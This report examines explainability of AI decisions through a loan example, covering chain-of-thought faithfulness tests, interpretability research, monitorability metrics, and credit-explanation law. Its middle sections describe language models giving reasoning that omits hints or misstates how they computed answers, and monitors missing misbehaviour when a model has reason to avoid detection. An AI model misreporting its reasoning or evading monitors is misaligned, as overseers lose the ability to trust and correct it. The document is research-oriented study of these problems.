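Unlike the 500 trees, which need an added tool to output a reason, a language model outputs text, so anyone can ask it for a reason and get one. Suppose a third lender pastes each application into a language model and asks for a decision. The model rejects our applicant, and when the loan officer asks why, it writes that two debts are too many on an income of 40,000. If the officer falsely told the model that it had approved the loan, it would probably write a fluent reason for that too.

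Language models can output reasons for more kinds of decision than most other systems can, but they are also among the hardest to understand. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a model performs billions of calculations for each word, and even its developers don't know how it does most things. By the definitions used here, the third lender's model is highly explainable but barely interpretable.

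### Three types of explanation

People use "the model's reasoning" for at least three types of explanation:

- A chain of thought is the text a language model writes as its working before it answers.
- A rationale is a reason the model writes afterwards, when someone asks for one.
- An account drawn from activations comes from researchers who study the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a text. The model doesn't write this account.

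Suppose the lender gives the model the loan formula. If the model writes "8 − 6 + 3 = 5, which is below 6" and then refuses the loan, it produces that decision from text that includes the 5. If it refuses at once and writes the same line only when the officer asks, the line can't have contributed to the refusal. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the officer can't tell from the line alone whether it describes what the model did.

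Even when the line comes first, the model may not have used it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work arguing that models need their chain of thought to solve sufficiently hard tasks. They add that on tasks too simple to require it, the text may be a rationalization unrelated to the real computation. The loan formula is easy for a current model, so the model may reach a refusal before it writes any working.

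Users often can't read the original chain of thought. When a provider shows a summary instead, the summary may omit hesitation and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*).

### How one model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's lighter models. Single neurons in such a model usually have several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a replacement for part of the model that was easier to interpret. Many of the replacement's 30 million units respond to a recognisable concept. The researchers traced how these units influence one another in producing an answer, then tested this account by suppressing or swapping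 concepts in the original model.

For 36 + 59, researchers found two paths that work in parallel. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other finds the last digit, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers also asked the model for the sum in one word and then asked how it got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. Yet the researchers found the same parallel paths behind the one-word answer. Their explanation is that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do sums through a different process.

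The rationale is partly right, since the model seems to have memorised the sum of 6 and 9. But the activations show a rough estimate instead of the carried 1 that the rationale describes.

The schoolbook account explains why 95 is the correct answer, and a pupil can check every step. The account drawn from activations explains how the network came to output 95. It doesn't help check the sum, because researchers could produce the same kind of account for a wrong answer. An engineer who wants to know why the model gets another sum wrong would still prefer the account drawn from activations.

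The two accounts fall short of faithfulness in different ways, so we can't score them on a single scale. The schoolbook account includes a step that the model apparently didn't take, while the other account leaves a lot out. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even then it captures only a small fraction of the mechanism. Adding detail to the schoolbook account, such as why people carry the 1, would make it a better arithmetic lesson without bringing it any closer to what the network did. If we scored each account on its own scale, rescaling one could reverse their order, as with the attribution and the rule. We can still reject the carried 1 as a description of the network, because that requires only evidence about what the network did.

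Accounts drawn from activations also differ from one another. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating these helices. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a circuit that solves several small problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes the remainders of the sum after division by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. These accounts need not conflict, because different models may add in different ways. Two accounts may also describe similar calculations at different levels of detail, since the last digit of a sum is its remainder after division by 10.

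Researchers can use the same methods to check a chain of thought. When Claude had to work out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found internal signs of the step it had written down, taking the square root of 64. When Claude had to give the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Their tools capture only part of the computation, so failing to find a step is weaker evidence than finding one, but it is still a good reason to distrust the written working.

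### Inserting a hint

Tracing activations requires access to the network, and Anthropic estimates that it takes a few hours of human effort even for prompts of a few dozen words. An easier way to test whether stated reasons are complete is to add an influence to the input and check whether the reasons mention it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the usual procedure for multiple-choice questions:

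1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the answer in the hint.
4. Count how often the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The result is usually called a faithfulness rate:

rate = cases where the hint changed the answer and the reasoning acknowledges it / cases where the hint changed the answer

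For the third lender, an examiner could take 200 applications that the model refuses and add the sentence "The branch manager would approve this one" to each. Suppose 40 of the refusals turn into approvals, and the manager appears in the chain of thought for 10 of those. The rate is 10/40 = 25%.

The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young recounts, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the position of the correct answers. These features systematically changed the models' answers but went unmentioned in their chains of thought.

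In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to newer models trained to write long chains of thought. They used six types of hint and questions from two standard collections, MMLU (general academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is a poor sign of completeness.

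Young then tested the same six types of hint, reworded, on 12 models with publicly available parameters. The models answered 498 questions, and the hints that added text changed 10,276 answers. A language model judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

| Type of hint | What Young added to the question | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
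| Sycophancy | A claim that a Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag that appears to contain the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | A statement of the answer the automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | An answer supposedly obtained by unauthorized access | 79.4% |
| Visual pattern | No text; the wrong answer always came first | Not included |

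The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference.

### What low and high rates show

A low rate shows that the chain of thought often leaves out something that influenced the decision. In the lending example, the manager's opinion apparently changed 40 decisions, and in 30 of them the officer could not tell from the chain of thought that the manager had any influence. The examiner can establish this without knowing how the model works.

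Some of the 40 decisions might have changed anyway, since language models often give different answers to the same question. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) corrects a similar score for this. Suppose a model passes a task in 40% of runs without a hint and in 80% with it. At least half of the passes with the hint are due to the hint. A reader of the chain of thought checks each of these passes for the hint's influence. The correction divides the share of passes where the reader detects it by one half, so detecting it in 50% of passes earns the full score of 1. The corrected score is fairer to the model, but it can't show whether the passes the reader identified are the ones that were due to the hint.

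A high rate doesn't show that the chains of thought are complete. If all 40 mentioned the manager, the examiner would know that they included one influence, in cases chosen because that influence mattered. They might still leave out the applicant's debts, or a street name that the model treats as a bad sign. A chain of thought that consisted only of "The manager would approve this, so approve" would pass the test.

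A high acknowledgment rate for one kind of hint also does little to predict the rate for others. Step-3.5-Flash acknowledged 75.3% of Young's hints overall but only 13.9% of those about an earlier conversation. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

The rate also depends on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment. The two figures therefore don't establish that the model's explanations became more complete.

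The choice of judge affects the measured rate even when the responses are identical. Young's second method first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", then sent only the remaining cases to a panel of language models. This gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by this method (98.9%) but seventh by the main judge (68.3%). The phrase search counted any mention of the hint, whereas the main judge assessed whether the reasoning relied on it. For the hint about the professor, the rate was 97.3% by the second method and 53.9% by the main judge. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but much less often presented the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer.

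Young also looked for hint-related keywords and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but the prompt only asked the model to select an answer, so a short reply without reasons is hardly surprising. Still, the gap shows that testing one type of explanation can't replace testing the other.

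*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, without adding hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. For example, a lender might ask whether applicant A is a better risk than applicant B, then whether B is a better risk than A, and get a well-argued "yes" to both. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

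### Tests that don't need a hint

Hint tests need models that follow hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the best models follow them less and less, which leaves too few cases to count. They quote Anthropic's statement in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that the company had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning. The problem doesn't yet affect every model. Young's hints still changed an average of 20% to 45% of answers, depending on the model.

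Mayne and colleagues instead use a prediction test like Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, with explanations that the model writes itself. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation delivers:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%.

The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, including one on income and one on heart disease. Five language models served as predictors. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair were real records that differed in at most two features. All 18 models' explanations helped the predictors, with gains between 11% and 37%. Chains of thought supported the same conclusion as explanations written for users.

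But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between killing four men by driving straight on and killing four women by swerving. It drove straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

A gain of 30% doesn't mean that an explanation is 30% complete. Some of the shortfall comes from models that don't answer consistently. For Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, even a perfect predictor could have reached only 77.8%. But some of the gain may have little to do with the model's actual reasons. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The gain fell in all five families they tested, which they take as evidence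 that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That seems fair, but a plausible reason from another model still provided most of the benefit.

Other researchers edit the chain of thought itself. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased them, and found that the answer depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others. An examiner could change "= 5" to "= 7" in the loan model's working before it decides. If the model still refuses the loan, it probably wasn't relying on that line. This tests whether the model uses what it writes, whereas a hint test checks whether it leaves something out, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

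Sun describes other approaches, including one that makes a model unlearn the knowledge behind a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. Training a model to do better on one faithfulness metric may not improve its results on others, as we would expect if the metrics test different claims. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes a more basic objection from Parcalabescu and Frank, that existing tests measure the consistency of a model's outputs, not its internal workings.

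Developers don't yet publish enough results to settle much of this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends a set of tests that combines hints, edits and paraphrases, and reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set. Anthropic and OpenAI report evaluations of faithfulness, but they run and present them differently.

### Measuring monitorability

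Some researchers have turned instead to monitorability, which is how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect a particular behaviour, such as cheating on a test. The reader, called a monitor, may be a person or another model. Emmons and colleagues prefer monitorability partly because measuring faithfulness directly would require a much better understanding of what happens inside a model.

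Researchers score a model's stated reasoning from 0 to 4 on each of two components, legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Another language model assigns the scores, and it gave lower coverage scores when the researchers deleted important steps. On difficult tasks that they had solved, five models averaged 97% to 100% of the maximum for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage.

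Coverage, which resembles completeness, measures whether the written reasoning would be enough for a reader to reach the answer. The model may still have reached it in another way. The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 would presumably get full marks for coverage, because it contains every step a person needs to reach 95. Emmons and colleagues keep coverage separate from faithfulness, and they use hard tasks because a model is more likely to need its written reasoning to solve them.

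Other tests score the monitor's verdicts. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses a measure from Guan and colleagues (2025):

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of affected cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected cases that it does not flag. Suppose a monitor reads the chains of thought for the examiner's 200 applications. It flags 32 of the 40 decisions that the manager's opinion changed, and wrongly flags 16 of the other 160. Its score is sensitivity times specificity, or 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged every application would score 1 × 0 = 0.

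In this example, however, a monitor could get a perfect score without reading any reasoning. The model had refused all 200 applicants before the examiner added the hint, so flagging every approval finds exactly the 40 changed decisions. In a real test by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified which answers a hint had changed, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the result doesn't show that the chains of thought contributed anything. Seven analyses of the model's internals also failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the changed answers, so whether the chains of thought were faithful remained unknown.

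Their other experiment had the opposite problem. Models looked for security flaws in computer code, and a jury of three language models judged each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect, based on the code, the chain of thought, the answer and a reference answer. The jury was right about the main model's analyses 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have been right 53% of the time. There was modest evidence that the chain of thought reflected the model's computation. Interfering with an internal signal linked to identifying a flaw changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random interference. The jury's low accuracy doesn't weaken this evidence, because a monitor can misjudge a faithful chain of thought.

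Li and colleagues conclude that evidence for faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, nor does evidence for monitorability establish faithfulness. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore reports the two separately, using Mayne and colleagues' normalized gain for faithfulness and g-mean² for monitorability.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* treats monitorability as an intrinsic property of the model, whereas Li and colleagues define it for a given class of monitors. The second view seems better because monitorability depends on the monitor, just as interpretability depends on the person. A score of 0.72 might rise if a more capable monitor read the same text.

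### OpenAI's statement about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial" in the model's system card and reports significantly lower scores than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

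*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage of the card explaining that OpenAI's standard evaluations measure how much incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour the chain of thought contains. A fall in this measure means that the text reveals less of what a monitor is looking for, but doesn't show that the text has become less true. The measure also can't be compared with the rates from hint tests, which count how often the text acknowledges one added influence.

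The company ran the evaluations under ordinary conditions and under conditions that gave the model a reason to avoid detection. It says its concerns about monitors missing misbehaviour rest largely on the second set of conditions. It also says its alignment evaluations show that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. If those flags depended partly on reading chains of thought, lower monitorability could have reduced their number, so the two results would not be independent.

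The cause of the decrease is unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, networks that pass a text through the same layers several times so they can do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts told the magazine they feared that other companies would take the technique further until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning steps at all. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

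## Writing requirements that can be tested

If a regulator writes, "The model must be explainable," the lender with the 500 trees could use the program that prints "Refused because your score was too low", and an examiner would have no grounds for failing it. That isn't how the trees reached the decision, but the rule doesn't require the reason to be true. It also doesn't specify who the reason is for, what kind of reason it should be or how much it has to cover.

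Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* that verifying software means comparing its behaviour with a document that states precisely what it should do. They would choose an explanation based on who receives it, what harm the system could do, what the law requires and what the system's operators need. The reader's expertise and available time affect how much detail to include.

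### A requirement for the refusal letters

The requirement below is for letters to refused applicants. It asks for counterfactual explanations because applicants can act on them.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Decision | Every loan refusal by the model currently in use |
| Audience | The refused applicant, who may know nothing about machine learning |
| Explanation type | Counterfactual: a change to one feature that would have brought approval, with the other two unchanged |
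| Scope | This applicant's refusal, and changes of up to 10,000 more income (in steps of 1,000), two debts fewer or three more years in the job |
| Completeness threshold | The letter gives the smallest sufficient change to every feature for which one exists within those limits |
| Faithfulness check | The examiner enters each stated change into the model, which must approve the applicant |
| Pass mark | In 200 refusals that the examiner picks at random, no letter states a false change and at least 190 meet the completeness threshold |

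Our applicant's letter would have to list an extra 5,000 of income, one fewer debt and one more year in the job. A letter that mentioned only the debt would be true but miss the completeness threshold. The examiner can find the right answers without trusting the lender's tool, by trying ten higher incomes, two lower debt counts and three longer periods in the job. That takes 15 runs of the model per applicant, or at most 3,000 for the whole sample. The method works equally well for the formula and the 500 trees.

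Another regulator might reasonably choose different numbers from those in the table. This regulator is stricter about false changes than about omissions because an applicant who believes a false letter may wait a year for nothing. Even if none of the 200 letters contains a false change, the examiner can only be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of all the lender's letters do.

Writing out the requirement also reveals a gap. An applicant with an income of 3, three debts and two years in the job scores 6 − 9 + 2 = −1. No single change within the limits is enough, since the best one, two fewer debts, raises the score only to 5, so an empty letter would meet the requirement. In such cases, the regulator should require the letter to give a combination of changes, such as two fewer debts and one more year in the job, which raises the score to 6.

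If the regulator wanted feature attributions instead, the requirement would also have to specify the baseline, the output to be explained and the rule for dividing credit among the features.

### A separate requirement for understanding

A lender could send perfect letters about a model that nobody at the company can follow. If the regulator also wants loan officers to understand the model, that needs its own requirement, for example:

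*Given a full description of the model and a day's practice, but no explanation tool, at least nine in ten loan officers must correctly predict 18 of 20 decisions, taking no more than two minutes for each.*

Half of the 20 applicants should be approvals, so that someone who guesses will get 18 or more right only about once in 5,000 attempts. The examiner should also choose applicants with both strengths and weaknesses, such as a high income and many debts, because common sense is enough to predict the decisions on other applicants. Officers using the formula should pass easily. With the 500 trees, a single decision could take almost three hours, so the officers would fail however good the letters were.

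People who can predict a model's decisions may still fail to notice bad ones. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see the model's coefficients were often worse at correcting its mistakes. A regulator who expects officers to catch errors should test whether they can. The examiner could give them several copies of the model, some with a planted fault such as a bonus for every debt after the fifth, and ask which copies have the fault.

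### Principal reasons under Regulation B

The US rule on credit refusals mentioned at the start of this report is part of Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the rule, with an official commentary, as *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender who refuses a loan must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The reasons must include the principal ones, and citing internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

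Regulation B requires the lender to list factors that counted against the applicant, which is much like a feature attribution without the numbers. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender must have actually considered or scored the factors it lists, so faithfulness is part of the requirement.

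The rule also requires a kind of completeness, because the lender must give every principal reason. But it doesn't define how much a factor has to matter to count as one, or fix the number of reasons. According to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

For lenders that use scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score. Suppose the second group has, on average, an income of 4, two debts and four years in the job.

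| | Income | Debts | Years in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our applicant's points | 8 | −6 | 3 |
| Average points, all applicants | 10 | −3 | 4 |
| Shortfall | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Average points, applicants at or just above the line | 8 | −6 | 4 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One lender could tell our applicant that debts were the main reason, and another using the same formula could give years in the job as the only reason. Both lenders' methods would be acceptable under the commentary. A regulator who wanted comparable letters would have to choose one of the baselines.

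The 500 trees don't give points for each factor, so neither method applies to them directly. The commentary accepts any other method that produces "substantially similar" results, but it doesn't include a test of similarity.

Regulation B does not require that the applicant understand the model or see why a factor matters. The lender must disclose the age of the applicant's car if it was an actual reason for the decision, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. A notice that lists "years in the job" also would not show our applicant that one more year would have been enough.

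### Meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the case as CK. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, yet the information it sent her indicated very good credit standing.

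The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what that meant for CK. The expert wanted the company to disclose the data it had used, its mathematical formula, CK's value on each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

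The Vienna court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A printout of the 500 trees would therefore fail, even though it is perfectly complete in Gilpin and colleagues' sense.

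The judgment doesn't prescribe one type of explanation, but the judges suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, so the letters in the worked requirement may largely meet the duty. The duty covers all *relevant* information about the procedure and principles, but the judgment sets no percentage for completeness, and somebody must still decide what is relevant.

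CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the main purpose of the explanation is to let her give her view of the decision and contest it. This requirement concerns what she can learn from the explanation. A lender could therefore meet it while using a model that nobody can simulate, but the model's complexity would not excuse a failure to explain it.

The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, but the judgment doesn't say how to test whether it is. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. This could also allow someone with more expertise than CK to check whether the explanation is true.

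### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate provisions for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems (*Article 13*), and for the people their decisions affect (*Article 86*). The European Commission's online edition gives both articles as amended in July 2026.

Article 13 is about deployers, such as a lender that buys its model from another company. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, with "an appropriate type and degree of transparency". This closely resembles the proposal that explainability consists of type and completeness, but the article doesn't specify which type or what degree. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable".

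Article 13 requires some understanding, and a regulator could test loan officers for it. However, "interpret" here is probably closer to Broniatowski's sense of grasping what an output means in context, which is less demanding than being able to follow the model. An officer might know what a refusal by the 500 trees means and when to distrust it without being able to work through the votes.

Article 86 gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. It doesn't further specify the type of explanation or how many elements count as main. "Clear and meaningful" implies that the person should be able to understand the explanation, but the article includes no test for this. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation,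 argues that these explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively.

The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. Since the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, Article 86 will probably matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision using a model's output.

An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force in July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems, including credit assessment systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 13 is among the postponed provisions.

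It is unclear whether an applicant refused credit can use Article 86 yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the article's starting date as 2 August 2026, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* still gives that as the Act's general date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit models as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

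Legislators can write more specific requirements. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a French law on government algorithms that requires disclosure of the data and their source, the parameters and their weights in the individual case, the operations carried out, and how much the algorithm contributed to the decision. An examiner could check a letter against that list, although someone who received all of this information might still not understand the decision.

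### Deriving metrics from legal duties

Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, worked from the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. They concluded that a metric suited to it should meet four conditions:

- It should measure how well explanations help people assess risks to the rights of those affected.
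- It should work for every kind of AI system that the law covers.
- It should adapt to the needs of different readers and to all high-risk uses.
- Information about the metric should be accessible, and other people should be able to reproduce its results.

One survey compared eight sets of metrics, grouped by the philosophical theory of explanation behind them. Metrics that rely on human judgement adapt well to different systems and readers, but they are expensive and hard to reproduce. Metrics based on causes can be cheaper and easier to reproduce, but they serve fewer purposes. The best overall match was a theory that treats explaining as answering questions. Two of the researchers who wrote the survey had designed a metric based on this theory. The comparison was qualitative, so it doesn't show that their metric works better in practice.

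Sovrano and colleagues leave truth out of explainability, on the grounds that a false explanation is still an explanation. This report's definition does the same. A metric could therefore meet all four conditions and still give a high score to a false letter. Regulation B and the judgment in CK's case both require the truth about what the lender or company did, so a regulator who adopts such a metric also needs a faithfulness check.

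Technical standards are meant to turn general duties into something companies can follow. Sovrano and colleagues cite a 2020 ISO/IEC report that recommends measuring the quality of explanations and discusses their continuity, consistency and selectivity. ISO/IEC published a newer specification in 2025. Work on standards for the AI Act has been slow, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites the delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

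### Explanations built to pass

One objection to fixed metrics is that lenders will design explanations to pass them. The worked requirement checks only whether the stated changes are true and complete, so a lender could pass with a letter that reads "x₂ − 1" where it should say "one debt fewer". A dishonest lender could also give the examiner one model and use another for real decisions. An explanation can also fail to match a decision without anyone being dishonest. In CK's case, the Vienna court saw clear signs that the information she received did not match the assessment that led to her being refused.

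Keeping the metric secret would make it harder to exploit, but honest lenders wouldn't know how their explanations would be measured, and the secrecy would violate Sovrano and colleagues' condition of accessibility. The examiner can instead publish the metric and keep the test cases secret.

A requirement can also combine the metric with a test of what readers understand. The examiner could show sample letters to 50 people who don't work in lending, describe a change in each applicant's circumstances, and ask whether the lender would now approve the loan. Readers of "x₂ − 1" would do badly. Some questions should have "the letter doesn't tell me" as the right answer, such as whether the applicant's friend with one debt would be approved, because people may apply a letter too broadly. The examiner should score these answers instead of asking whether people liked the letters, since Hase and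 Bansal found that ratings poorly predicted which explanations helped.

To detect a lender who shows the examiner a different model from the one it uses, the regulator could follow up applicants who made the stated change and applied again. If the lender still refuses many of them, either the letters were wrong or something else changed in the meantime, such as the model or the applicants' other details. The regulator could tell which only if the lender had kept records of its decisions and old versions of the model. Beaudouin and colleagues count such records among the costs of explanation, partly because privacy rules generally favour deleting them early.

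Reader tests also cost money, so it makes sense to run them only when the lender changes the wording or design of its letters, and to run the automated check on many letters. A lender could still tailor its letters to the reader test, but if each test uses new readers and new cases, the easiest way to pass may be to write letters that help people predict the lender's real decisions.
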